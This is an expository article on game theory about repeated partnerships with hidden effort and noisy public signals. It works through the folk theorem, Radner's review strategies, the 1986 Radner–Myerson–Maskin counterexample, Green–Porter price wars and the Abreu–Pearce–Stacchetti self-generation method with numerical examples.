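# When patience does not bring efficiency: hidden effort, noisy monitoring and the limits of the folk theorem

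## Hidden effort, public signals and the folk theorem

In game theory, a folk theorem is a result about people who interact repeatedly. If they care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves, including the patterns that are best for the group. The name refers to a version that game theorists passed around in the 1950s before anyone had published it. The classical versions assume that everyone sees what everyone else has done, but two partners who split the earnings of a business usually can't see how hard the other works. Each sees the accounts at the end of the year, and a bad year may mean that the other slacked off or that customers stayed away. Since the 1980s economists have been working out what patience can still achieve for such partners, though in some cases no amount of it brings them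 to the efficient outcome.

### One year of work

Suppose that each partner either works or shirks. Working costs a partner 4, in a unit that measures both money and effort, and adds 6 on average to the earnings, which the two split equally. If both work, earnings average 12, so each receives 6 and is left with 2 after subtracting the cost of effort. If only one works, earnings average 6 and each receives 3, which leaves the shirker with 3 and the worker with -1. In the table, partner 1's payoff comes first.

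| | Partner 2 works | Partner 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1 works** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

(Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, the slides of a graduate course at MIT, uses the same payoffs without the story about costs.)

Whatever partner 2 does, partner 1 gets 1 more by shirking. A partner who works bears the whole cost of 4 but keeps only half of the 6, so working leaves the worker 1 worse off even though it leaves the two partners together 2 better off. Both therefore shirk and get nothing, a problem economists call free-riding. Mutual shirking is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing their own choice alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can be better off without somebody else being worse off. Mutual shirking is inefficient because both partners would be better off if both worked,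 getting 2 each instead of 0.

No rule for dividing up all the earnings, equal or otherwise, makes efficient effort an equilibrium. Holmstrom (1982) showed this in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, and Border (2004), a set of notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, fills gaps in the original proof. Border's proof covers any number of people and any sharing rule, smooth or not. In the example above, suppose earnings are certain and come in at 6 instead of 12 because one partner shirked. The sharing rule depends only on the total, so the shares cannot depend on who shirked. To deter both partners, the shortfall must reduce each one's share by at least 4, the effort that shirking saves. These reductions would total at least 8, but earnings have fallen by only 6.

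The partners could get round this if they were willing to give up some of their earnings. They might agree to take 6 each when earnings reach 12 and nothing when they don't. A shirker would then save 4 and lose 6. But someone else would have to take the 6 that the business still earns when one partner shirks. Holmstrom saw that an outside owner could do this, which gives firms with such an owner an advantage over partnerships that pay everything out to the people who do the work.

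### Repetition when everyone sees everything

Partners who meet again next year have another way to punish each other: they can stop working. To study this, game theorists take the one-period game, which they call the stage game, and let the same players play it in periods 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to today's. A player who receives u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on has the normalised payoff

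(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts payoffs in the repeated game on the same scale as payoffs in the stage game. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 in every period has a discounted sum of 20, and multiplying by 0.1 brings it back to 2. Models in continuous time instead use a discount rate r and weight a payoff t units of time away by e^(−rt). Players become arbitrarily patient as δ goes to 1 or r goes to 0.

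The feasible payoffs are the entries of the table and all their weighted averages, which the partners can produce by taking turns or by tossing a coin that both can see. A payoff is individually rational for a player if it is at least the player's minmax payoff, the lowest that the others can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the partnership the minmax payoff is 0, because a partner who always shirks gets at least 0, and the other can prevent them from getting more by shirking too. The payoffs that are both feasible and individually rational run from (0, 0) up to an efficient frontier that passes through (2, 2) and ends at the points where one partner gets 2⅔ and the other gets 0.

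If the partners can observe each other's effort, an assumption called perfect monitoring, they can both follow a grim trigger strategy, working as long as both have always worked and shirking forever once either has shirked. A partner who keeps working gets 2. One who shirks gets 3 today and 0 ever after, for a normalised payoff of 3(1 − δ). Working is therefore worthwhile when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), that is, when δ is at least 1/3. Shirking yields only 1.5 at δ = 0.5, but it yields 2.25 at δ = 0.25, so the partners would no longer keep working. The threat to shirk forever is also credible, because once both are shirking, neither gains by going back to work alone. An equilibrium like this, whose strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, is called subgame perfect.

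Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, generalised the idea. If the players are patient enough, the threat of permanently reverting to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game can support, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than that Nash equilibrium does. This result is enough for the partnership because no harsher threat exists there. The stage-game equilibrium already holds everyone to their minmax payoff, as Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games* for games of this type.

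In other games the stage-game equilibrium gives players fairly high payoffs, so supporting low payoffs takes a harsher punishment, which may also hurt the punishers. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed in the 1970s that players who do not discount at all would still carry out the punishment, because anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn, for longer, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, found that this scheme can fail with discounting. In their example a punisher has to accept −2 a period in order to hold the victim at 0. Each punishment must then last longer than the one it enforces, but players who discount give little weight to distant periods, so the extra length adds little to its severity.

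Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is to have both minmax each other for a fixed number of periods after any deviation and then return to the agreed path. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it, so the players must complete it to return to good payoffs. With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to minmax each other at once. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have the others minmax the deviator for a while and then give each punisher a small permanent bonus that the deviator does not get. To make these bonuses possible, they require the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, a condition that two-player games do not need. By the resulting perfect-monitoring folk theorem, for any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minmax payoff, there is a level of patience above which some subgame perfect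 equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs.

Fudenberg and Maskin show why the condition matters with a game in which three players each choose one of two options, and all receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no equilibrium of the repeated game pays less than 1/4, whatever δ is. Whatever the three plan to do, at least one can secure at least 1/4 in the current period by switching. If a is the lowest equilibrium payoff, that player can count on at least (1 − δ)/4 + δa, so a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa, which implies a ≥ 1/4. Because the players' payoffs are identical, any reward for punishing a deviator rewards the deviator equally.

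Full dimension is a stronger condition than the argument needs. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, replaced it with the condition that no two players have equivalent payoffs, where two players' payoffs are equivalent if changing the zero point and scale turns one into the other. This condition is necessary for the theorem in a large class of games.

### When the partners see only the accounts

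Under grim trigger with visible effort, the partners get the full 2 each once δ reaches 1/3, and the punishment doesn't reduce their payoffs because neither ever sets it off. This no longer holds when earnings depend partly on luck. Suppose a good year brings in 14 and a bad year loses 6, and the probability of a good year is 0.9 if both partners work, 0.6 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Average earnings are then 12, 6 and 0, so the payoff table is the same as above. If earnings were certain, each partner could work out the other's effort by subtraction, but now effort is truly hidden. Partners who both work still have a bad year one time in ten, so if a bad year sets off the grim trigger, they would stop working for good after ten years on average.

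This is imperfect public monitoring, in which everyone sees the same signal and the actions affect its probability but don't determine it. A bad year has probability 0.1 when both work and 0.4 when one shirks. The ratio of the two, here 4, is the signal's likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a bad year indicates that someone shirked, but not who.

Each partner sees the accounts and also remembers their own past effort, which the other never saw. If they act on such memories, each has to guess what the other remembers, and the analysis becomes very difficult. Most of the literature therefore looks at perfect public equilibria (PPE), in which strategies depend only on the history of public signals and form a Nash equilibrium after every such history. The restriction is fairly mild. Manea shows that a player whose opponents all use public strategies loses nothing by using one too. Any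 equilibrium without randomisation also has a public counterpart with the same outcomes. Players who randomise can sometimes do better by remembering their own past actions, so a proof that every PPE is inefficient does not necessarily apply to every equilibrium.

What the restriction buys is that a player's whole future, after any signal, boils down to one number: the continuation value, the player's expected discounted payoff from the next period on. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, used this to break the infinite game into one-period problems. In the partnership, shirking brings 1 extra today, with weight 1 − δ, and makes a bad year 0.3 more likely. Let G and B be the continuation values after a good and a bad year. A partner whose colleague works will work too if

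0.3 × δ(G − B) ≥ 1 − δ.

At δ = 0.9 a bad year has to cost each partner about 0.37 in continuation value.

The players can impose such a loss in two ways. The first is value burning, which lowers their total continuation value. Punishments in a strongly symmetric equilibrium burn value because all players act alike after every history, so when one partner's continuation value falls, the other's falls too. The second is to transfer continuation value from one partner to the other, which hardly changes the total. For example, one partner might work for a while as the other takes it easy. Transfers waste less value, provided the players have some way to tell who should bear the loss.

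When signals are noisy, players usually cannot reach full efficiency at any δ below 1, so the folk theorem for these games is a statement about limits. It holds if equilibrium payoffs come arbitrarily close to every feasible and individually rational payoff as δ goes to 1, and it fails if even one such payoff stays out of reach. In the three-player matching game, the unreachable payoffs are the bad ones, and the efficient payoff of 1 each is easy to sustain. With hidden effort, the failure at issue is that the best equilibrium payoffs stay a fixed distance from the efficient frontier as δ goes to 1. There would be no such failure if the best the partners could manage rose from 1.9 each at δ = 0.9 to 1.99 at δ = 0.99 and 1.999 at δ = 0.999, but there would be if it stayed at 1.9 however patient they were, even though 1.9 is far better than the 0 of the one-shot game. Radner, Myerson and Maskin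 (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, constructed the first partnership with this failure, and Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, gave conditions on the signals under which patience does restore efficiency. Whether patience brings efficiency can also depend on the class of equilibria, since strongly symmetric equilibria may fall short where other PPE do not.

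### Games that change as they go

In a repeated game, the payoff table is the same every time, so last year's effort affects this year only through what the players remember and how they choose to respond. Many joint projects are different because the work leaves something behind, such as a stock of capital, a better technology or a changed belief about whether the project can succeed. Game theorists call this the state, and they call a game stochastic if its state changes over time, partly in response to what the players do.

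The state gives players something to react to besides each other's record. In a Markov equilibrium, behaviour depends only on the current state, not on how it was reached. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) informally describes such strategies as depending only on past events that still matter for payoffs. In the repeated partnership, no past event still matters for payoffs, so the only Markov equilibrium has both partners shirking forever. All the cooperation in the folk theorem therefore comes from strategies that this definition excludes. When there is a state, however, players can work a good deal in a Markov equilibrium.

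Often the partners eventually stop working. The stopping threshold is the level of a stock or belief at which they stop. For example, two prospectors who dig until they put the chance of gold at 10 per cent have a stopping threshold of 10 per cent. The single-agent threshold is the level at which one of them would stop if digging alone. Efficiency in such a game depends partly on when the partners stop, so they can work hard and still be inefficient because they stop too soon.

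## Two partners and one noisy outcome: the 1986 counterexample

In the early 1980s most of what economists had proved about hidden effort in long relationships was encouraging. Much of it concerned a principal and an agent, such as the owner of a business and its manager. The owner sees the results but not the manager's effort. If they deal with each other only once, they face a dilemma. A manager who dislikes risk should get the same wage whether results are good or bad, leaving the owner to bear the risk, but a manager on a fixed wage has no reason to work. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, showed that many repetitions largely remove this dilemma. For any efficient arrangement that both prefer to the one-period equilibrium, a long enough game has strategies that give each of them nearly as much on average as the arrangement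 would, and neither can gain more than a small amount by departing from those strategies.

In that result the game ends after a fixed number of periods, the players do not discount future payoffs, and the strategies are only approximately an equilibrium. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, removed all three limitations, using a scheme that resembles the way many firms treat their managers.

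### How a long review works

The owner pays the manager the efficient fixed wage for R periods, whatever the outcomes, and then counts the successes. If the agreed effort succeeds with probability a in each period, the owner expects aR successes and passes the manager if there are at least aR − B, where B is an allowance for bad luck. A new review then begins, but if the manager failed, the two first spend M periods in the one-period equilibrium, with its worse pay and lower effort.

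If B is too small, managers who work as agreed will often fail, and if it is too large, managers can slack off safely. A long review eases both problems because the effect of luck on the number of successes grows only with the square root of R. Radner therefore lets B grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R itself. Suppose a is 0.8 and B is half of R to the power ¾. In a review of 100 periods, the allowance is about 16 successes. A manager who works as agreed then fails at most 6.4 per cent of the time, while one who slacks can fall short by about 16 successes and still pass. In a review of 10,000 periods, the allowance is 500. The chance of an undeserved fail is now at most 0.64 per cent and the tolerated shortfall is only 5 per 100 periods, and both go to zero as R grows.

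The penalty M is proportional to R, so failing a longer review brings a larger penalty. A manager who always works as agreed gets nearly the full efficient payoff. Slacking within the allowance adds little to that, and slacking beyond it leads to penalties that outweigh the effort saved. The manager's best response therefore rarely results in a failed review, and it gives the owner nearly the payoff they agreed on.

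The manager's best response, though, is to vary effort with progress toward the quota. A manager who meets it early can coast until the review ends, and one who has fallen hopelessly behind may as well give up. Once the quota is met, the owner would like to stop paying the wage, so the manager deters this by threatening a penalty phase too. Because of the coasting and giving up, Radner doubted that review strategies are the best equilibria for any given discount factor. They still come close to efficiency if the review is long and the players are patient enough that its result matters to them on the first day. For any gap from the efficient payoffs, however small, sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium in which neither falls short by more than that.

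### Errors that cost nothing

Players who do not discount, and care only about their average payoff over an infinite future, can do even better. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, studied an insurer who cannot see how carefully a client looks after an insured asset. The insurer charges a low premium as long as the client's average past claim is no more than a careful client's expected damage plus a margin. Otherwise the insurer charges so much that the client would do better uninsured.

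With no margin at all, even a careful client would pay the high premium infinitely often. With a fixed margin, a client could permanently take a little less care. Rubinstein and Yaari avoid both errors by letting the margin shrink to zero slowly. After t contracts it is

√(2λσ² log log t / t),

where σ² is the variance of the damage and λ is any number above 1. Suppose a careful client has a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole asset in each period, and measure claims as a fraction of its value. For λ just above 1 the insurer tolerates an average claim of about 0.152 after 100 contracts, but only about 0.106 after 10,000. By a theorem of probability called the law of the iterated logarithm, a client who is always careful will exceed the margin only finitely many times. A finite number of penalties has no effect on an infinite average, so the insurer's mistakes cost the client nothing. A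 client who keeps taking too little care gains nothing either, because the shrinking margin eventually exposes it. Any outcome that both sides prefer to having no insurance can therefore be enforced, including the efficient ones, provided that the insurer can commit to the pricing rule in advance.

Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, proved a similar result for partnerships. If payoffs are long-run averages, partners who see only their joint results can sustain efficient effort in a Nash equilibrium. The next article in the same issue, by Radner, Myerson and Maskin, showed that patient partners who discount the future need not come close to what they could achieve without discounting, even though a patient principal and agent do. The counterexample had been circulating since 1983, and Radner mentioned it as an exception in the closing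 notes of the 1985 paper.

### A partnership with success or failure

Radner and colleagues consider two partners who choose efforts a₁ and a₂, each of which can be any number from zero up. Their venture succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, or with certainty if the sum is 1 or more. Success is worth 1 to each of them and failure is worth 0. Effort costs partner i an amount qaᵢ², so that each further unit costs more than the last, and q measures how costly effort is overall. Partner i's expected payoff in one period is

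min(a₁ + a₂, 1) − qaᵢ².

In a single period, a partner who adds a little effort gains 1 per unit from the higher chance of success and loses 2qaᵢ per unit from the effort itself, so each partner chooses aᵢ = 1/(2q). The venture then succeeds with probability 1/q, and each partner's expected payoff is 1/q − 1/(4q) = 3/(4q). These efforts are the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game when q is above 1.

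For the pair, however, a unit of effort is worth 2, so if they share the work equally, each should increase effort until 2qa = 2, which gives a = 1/q. The chance of success is then 2/q, and each partner gets 2/q − 1/q = 1/q. (q must be at least 2, since otherwise 2/q would exceed 1.) Efficient effort is twice the equilibrium effort, and the payoff is a third higher. At q = 2.8, for example, partners acting in their own interest would each choose an effort of 0.179 and get 0.268, but if both chose an effort of 0.357, each would get 0.357.

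Now they repeat this forever with a common discount factor δ, and neither ever learns the other's effort.

### Why patience does not close the gap

Let v be the highest payoff, averaged over the two partners, in any equilibrium of the repeated game. After a success in the first period, the partners face an infinite game identical to the original, and their play from then on must be an equilibrium of it. Their average continuation value therefore cannot exceed v. If they are already in the best equilibrium, they have nothing better to gain from success, so the incentive to work has to come from punishing failure.

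Suppose that a failure lowers each partner's continuation value from v to y. Measured in today's payoffs, this is a loss of g = δ(v − y)/(1 − δ). A unit of effort now gains a partner 1 + g, the 1 from the success itself and the g from avoiding punishment, so each chooses a = (1 + g)/(2q) and the chance of success is p = (1 + g)/q. The average payoff is today's payoff and the continuation value, weighted by patience:

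v = (1 − δ)(p − qa²) + δ[v − (1 − p)(v − y)].

Subtracting δv from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ gives

v = p − qa² − (1 − p)g.

The discount factor has dropped out. The partners' payoff is what they earn in a period, less the punishment g multiplied by the probability 1 − p that they fail and incur it. Substituting for p and a turns this into

v = 3(1 + g)²/(4q) − g.

The graph of this against g curves upwards, so its highest point is at one end of the range. At g = 0 there is no punishment and the partners get the one-shot payoff, 3/(4q). At g = q − 1, which is just enough to make success certain, they get 1 − q/4. For q between 2 and 3 the payoff with punishment is larger, so no equilibrium gives the partners more than 1 − q/4 on average, at any δ below 1. At q = 3 the two payoffs are equal, and for larger q the one-shot payoff is larger. So when q is 3 or more, no equilibrium beats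 the one-shot payoff on average, however patient the partners are.

Between the ends, punishment lowers the partners' payoff by more than the extra effort raises it. At q = 2.8, they need a punishment of g = 1 to get the efficient effort. They would then succeed with probability 0.714 and earn 0.357 before punishment. But they would fail with probability 0.286, so the expected punishment would be 0.286. That would leave them with 0.071, far less than the 0.268 they get without cooperating.

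The partners cannot do better by punishing one more than the other. The chance of success depends only on the sum of their efforts, which depends only on the total punishment. Dividing that total unevenly makes one partner work harder and the other less hard. The chance of success stays the same, but the total cost of effort rises because cost grows with the square of effort. An uneven split of the proceeds has the same effect, and Radner (1989) emphasises in his survey *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory* that the inefficiency persists under any sharing rule. Punishing success instead of failure weakens the incentive to work.

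### The best equilibrium has too much effort

The partners can reach the bound of 1 − q/4 with a grim trigger strategy. Each puts in an effort of ½ until the first failure, after which both revert to the one-shot effort forever. With efforts of ½ the venture is certain to succeed, so a failure proves that somebody worked less, and its likelihood ratio is infinite. If neither partner deviates, the punishment never starts and no value is lost.

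The partners instead lose by working too hard. At q = 2.8 efficient effort is 0.357, and going up to ½ raises each partner's cost from 0.357 to 0.7 but the chance of success only from 0.714 to 1. Each partner ends up with 0.300 rather than 0.357. Efficient effort would avoid the extra cost, but the partners would then fail more than a quarter of the time through bad luck alone and would have to punish those failures.

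This equilibrium exists when δ is at least 4q/(3q + 3). For lower δ, permanent reversion to the one-shot effort is too weak a threat to keep both partners at ½. The table compares two values of q. Its fourth row covers efficient arrangements in which the partners share the work unequally.

| | q = 2.8 | q = 2.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium payoff, 3/(4q) | 0.268 | 0.254 |
| Best average equilibrium payoff for patient partners, 1 − q/4 | 0.300 | 0.263 |
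| Efficient payoff with equal effort, 1/q | 0.357 | 0.339 |
| Lowest average payoff on the efficient frontier, 27/(32q) | 0.301 | 0.286 |
| Patience needed for the best equilibrium | 0.982 | 0.996 |

Patient partners get a fraction (q − 1)(3 − q) of the possible gain over the one-shot equilibrium. This fraction is 36 per cent at q = 2.8 and about 10 per cent at q = 2.95.

An average payoff of 0.300 rules out the efficient outcome that gives each partner 0.357, but not necessarily those in which they share the work unequally, because their average payoff is then lower. Among efficient outcomes in which neither partner has a negative payoff, the average is lowest when one puts in 3/(2q) and gets a payoff of zero, while the other puts in half as much and gets 27/(16q). Their average is then 27/(32q), which at q = 2.8 is 0.301, above the 0.300 average in the best equilibrium. So a straight line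 separates all the equilibrium payoffs from the whole efficient frontier, whatever the discount factor.

The separation requires 1 − q/4 to be less than 27/(32q), or 8q² − 32q + 27 > 0. For q above 2, this holds when q exceeds 2 + √(5/8), about 2.791. Radner and colleagues state the result for q between this number and 3. It also holds when q is 3 or more, where the best equilibrium average is 3/(4q), or 24/(32q). At lower values of q, the comparison does not rule out every efficient outcome. With q = 2.5, equilibria average at most 0.375, so the partners cannot get the efficient 0.4 each, but the most unequal efficient outcomes average only 0.3375, so the argument does not exclude them.

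The published proof assumes that the partners do not randomise. Radner and colleagues say that the result extends to partners who do, but they omit the argument because of its length. Randomising can matter in games of this kind. For a version with a limited set of effort levels, Obara (2000), in *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, constructed an equilibrium that does better than the best symmetric PPE and in which partners act on their own past efforts as well as on the public record. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that such strategies can also improve on public ones in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because they sometimes let players make better use of the same signals.

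### The jump at zero discounting

At q = 2.8, the best average payoff is 0.300 whether δ is 0.99 or 0.999999. At δ = 1, where only the long-run average counts, it is 0.357. With perfect monitoring, the folk theorem rules out such a jump for two players.

The jump occurs because the partners have less to deter at δ = 1. For any δ below 1, a partner saves something by slacking in a single period, so the partners have to make that unprofitable. As δ rises, a single period matters less, and the punishment can be smaller relative to the whole future. But the payoff from that single period, against which the partners must weigh the punishment, shrinks in the same proportion. Because they run the same risk of failure in every later period, punishment takes the same share of their payoff at every δ below 1. At δ = 1, slacking for any finite number of periods doesn't raise a partner's long-run average,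 so the partners only have to deter slacking that never really stops. Ever longer reviews can detect that while making undeserved punishments so rare that they do not affect the average.

Long reviews do not restore efficiency when partners discount future payoffs. Radner observes in the survey that any test that can detect slacking will sometimes fail partners who did what they should. Making the resulting punishment temporary reduces the loss but does not remove it. Waiting until the end of a review to punish anyone does not help either, because each success or failure during the review changes the partners' chance of passing, and with it their continuation values. In the best equilibrium, a success cannot raise their average continuation value above v, so the inequality that limits them in a simple scheme also applies here.

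### One hidden partner or two

The owner and the manager discount too, and their reviews also sometimes fail a manager by mistake, yet patience brings them close to efficiency. Radner and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of people whose effort is hidden. Anyone whose effort is hidden must be better off after good results than after bad ones. If only the manager's effort is hidden, the owner can transfer continuation value to the manager after a success and take more after a failure, so the pair can stay close to the efficient frontier throughout.

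Two partners whose effort is hidden both need a reward after a success and a punishment after a failure. Neither partner's reward can come out of the other's payoff, because both need their rewards at the same time. Some feasible outcome must therefore give both partners more than their average payoffs, so those averages lie inside the frontier. Radner and colleagues add that the distance to the frontier does not shrink as the partners become more patient.

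Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, works through both cases with simple numbers. In the first, an agent can work, which lowers his payoff by ⅛ and gives an even chance of high output, or shirk, which guarantees low output. The agent dislikes risk, so the efficient frontier is curved and varying his payoff loses some value. In a repeated relationship, the agent's continuation value after high output has to exceed that after low output by only (1 − δ)/(4δ), which is 0.028 at δ = 0.9 and 0.0025 at δ = 0.99. Over such a short distance the frontier is almost straight, so moving along it loses almost no value. The loss is proportional to the square of the distance, so it shrinks faster than the weight 1 − δ of a single period. Patience thus removes nearly all of the inefficiency caused by the agent's dislike of risk.

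In Maskin's partnership, the frontier is straight even without repetition. Two partners who do not mind risk can each work at a cost of 3. They produce either 12 or nothing, and the chance of 12 is ⅔ if both work, ⅓ if one does and zero if neither does. Shirking lowers the chance of 12 by ⅓, so to be willing to work, each partner must get at least 9 more when output is 12 than when it is nothing. Together they need a difference of 18, but output varies by only 12. This is the same obstacle Holmstrom found when output is certain. Repetition in effect straightens the frontier, so it cannot solve a one-period problem that arises even when the frontier is straight.

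Maskin then adds a third possible output, 8, which removes the difficulty. If both partners work, they produce 12 with probability ⅓, 8 with probability ½ and nothing with probability ⅙. Output cannot be 8 if partner 1 shirks, or 12 if partner 2 shirks. They can therefore agree that partner 1 takes everything when output is 8 and partner 2 takes everything when it is 12. Each expects to receive 4 by working, which covers the cost of 3, and would receive nothing by shirking. Both work and no output is wasted, even though neither sees what the other does.

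The 1986 article overstated how general the example was when it called it "fully representative of the general case", citing a workshop paper by Fudenberg and Maskin. According to Maskin's later account, the inefficiency depends crucially on there being only two possible outcomes. If the partners see only success or failure, they cannot tell which of them slacked, and the conditions of the 1994 folk theorem exclude such signals.

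## What deterring shirking costs, 1984 to 1991

In the best equilibrium of the 1986 partnership, nobody ever carries out a punishment, because the partners work so hard that they cannot fail. Few groups can rule out bad luck. The members of a cartel agree to restrict output to keep prices high, but they cannot prevent demand from falling. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how such firms can still sustain collusion by fighting price wars, even though none of them has cheated.

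### Price wars without a culprit

Each member of a cartel would earn more by secretly cutting its price to sell more than its share. In the 1960s the economist George Stigler argued that this is the greatest obstacle to collusion in markets that new firms cannot enter. In Green and Porter's version, several firms sell an identical product and each chooses its output in secret. Holding output down is the hidden effort, and overproducing is shirking. All the firms see the market price, which depends on their total output and on demand, but none sees demand itself. A low price can mean that demand was weak or that a firm overproduced.

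The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, they all restrict output. Once the price falls below it, they all switch to the outputs of the one-period Nash equilibrium, called the Cournot equilibrium, where profits are lower. This price war lasts a fixed number of periods, and then they restrict output again. A firm that overproduces gains a little today but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the two effects balance for the last unit each firm produces.

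Levin (2006) explains in *Repeated Games II* that a lower trigger price means fewer price wars but a stronger temptation to overproduce, while longer wars deter overproduction better but lose more profit. Even the best combination of trigger price and war length yields less than monopoly profits. Green and Porter add that under the most profitable scheme of this kind, firms also give up some profit in normal times, because they then need fewer and shorter wars.

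In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work that out. When the price collapses, they all know that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway. During the war, no firm can gain by producing less on its own, since each one's Cournot output is its best reply to the others'. If the firms agreed to overlook low prices caused by weak demand, overproducing would no longer risk a price war, and they would all start doing it.

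Green and Porter illustrate the pattern with a trade association that publishes prices every week. If the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks, the firms collude for 40 weeks on average between wars, so there is about one war a year. They are at war a fifth of the time, so even very patient firms would keep only four fifths of the extra profit from unbroken collusion. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the cartel that set American rail freight rates in the 1880s, which Green and Porter took as presumptive evidence that the railways had behaved in this way.

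In Green and Porter's model, price wars keep the cartel going. Economists had usually read price wars as a sign that a cartel was falling apart, and some concluded that governments did not need to intervene in a market where price wars kept breaking out.

### Today's signal and tomorrow's payoffs

Cournot output and a fixed number of weeks are convenient choices for a price war, but firms could punish each other in many other ways. They could fight harder for a shorter time, or let the length of the war depend on how far the price fell. There are too many such strategies to check one by one, so Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti searched through payoffs instead.

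Their method, like the 1986 argument, starts from the fact that whatever the players do after today's signal must itself be an equilibrium of the original game. The continuation values that follow each signal therefore belong to the set of equilibrium payoffs. Every payoff in that set can be built from one period of play and a rule that assigns continuation values from the same set to each signal. Under this rule, today's payoff and the expected continuation value, weighted by 1 − δ and δ, must add up to the payoff being built, and no player may gain by acting differently today.

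Abreu and colleagues call a set of payoffs self-generating if the players can build every member of it in this way from other members. All the payoffs in a bounded self-generating set are equilibrium payoffs. The players can start from any payoff in the set and follow its prescription for today. The signal then determines which member of the set comes next, with its own prescription for tomorrow, and so on for ever. Together these prescriptions form a complete strategy from which nobody wants to deviate at any date. Without the bound, the players could support any payoff with promises they never keep. At δ = 0.9, for example, they could earn nothing today and justify a payoff of 9 by promising 10 tomorrow, 11.1 the day after, then 12.3.

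The set of all PPE payoffs is the largest bounded set that generates itself. One way to find it is to start with a larger set and repeatedly remove payoffs that the players cannot support. In the earlier partnership, each partner gets 2 if both work and can gain 1 by shirking. Suppose the accounts are noisier, so that a good year brings in 15, a bad year loses 15, and the chance of a bad year is 0.1 if both work, 0.3 if one does and 0.5 if neither does. Average earnings are still 12, 6 and 0, so the payoff table is unchanged. Let δ be 0.9, and consider only strongly symmetric equilibria, in which both partners always have the same continuation value.

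No equilibrium can give them more than 2 each, so begin by supposing that they can promise each other anything from 0 to 2. Shirking gains a partner 1 today, with weight 0.1, and makes a bad year 0.2 more likely. A bad year must therefore cost each of them 0.1/(0.9 × 0.2), or 0.556, in continuation value. The best they can do is to work today, keep the full 2 after a good year and drop to 1.444 after a bad one, which is worth

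0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (2 − 0.1 × 0.556) = 1.95.

So no symmetric equilibrium has a payoff above 1.95. The partners therefore cannot promise each other more than 1.95 for next year either, and repeating the calculation from 1.95 lowers the ceiling to 1.905. Another round lowers it to 1.865. The ceiling keeps falling towards 1.5 but never goes below it, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (1.5 − 0.1 × 0.556) is 1.5.

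With 1.5 as the best payoff, a bad year has to lower each partner's payoff from then on to 0.944. The partners can do this with a random draw that both see, continuing as before with probability 0.63 and stopping work for good with probability 0.37. Wolitzky's lecture slides call this strategy tolerant grim trigger, and no strongly symmetric equilibrium does better. Ordinary grim trigger gives them only 1.05 each at δ = 0.9 and 0.18 at δ = 0.99. Its value goes to zero as they become more patient, because a bad year eventually comes and ends work for good, and patient partners give more weight to the idle years that follow.

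A punishment can also be temporary. In an example of Levin's, two players get 1 each if both work, and they work after every good result and shirk after every bad one. While shirking, they sometimes get a good result by luck, and then both go back to work. Suppose that good results have a probability of 0.95 if both work, 0.4 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. At δ = 0.9, each player's payoff is worth 0.89 after a good result and 0.65 after a bad one. These two values form a self-generating set, since every result leads to one of them.

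### The price of a noisy test

The ceiling of 1.5 does not depend on the choice of δ = 0.9. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general formula for it, which takes a few lines to derive.

Let π be each player's payoff when all of them work, g the extra payoff from shirking for one period, and f the chance of failure when all work. If one player shirks, the chance of failure rises to ℓf, where ℓ is the likelihood ratio. Let v be the best strongly symmetric payoff and L the continuation value that everyone loses after a failure. Since the players can promise each other nothing better than v after a success,

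v = (1 − δ)π + δ(v − fL).

Subtracting δv from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ gives

v = π − f × δL/(1 − δ).

The last term is the value that the players burn, on average, by punishing failures that were nobody's fault. They would like L to be as small as possible, but it still has to deter shirking. A shirker raises the chance of failure by (ℓ − 1)f, so the players need

(ℓ − 1)f × δL ≥ (1 − δ)g.

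If L is just large enough to satisfy this, then f × δL/(1 − δ) equals g/(ℓ − 1), and so

v = π − g/(ℓ − 1).

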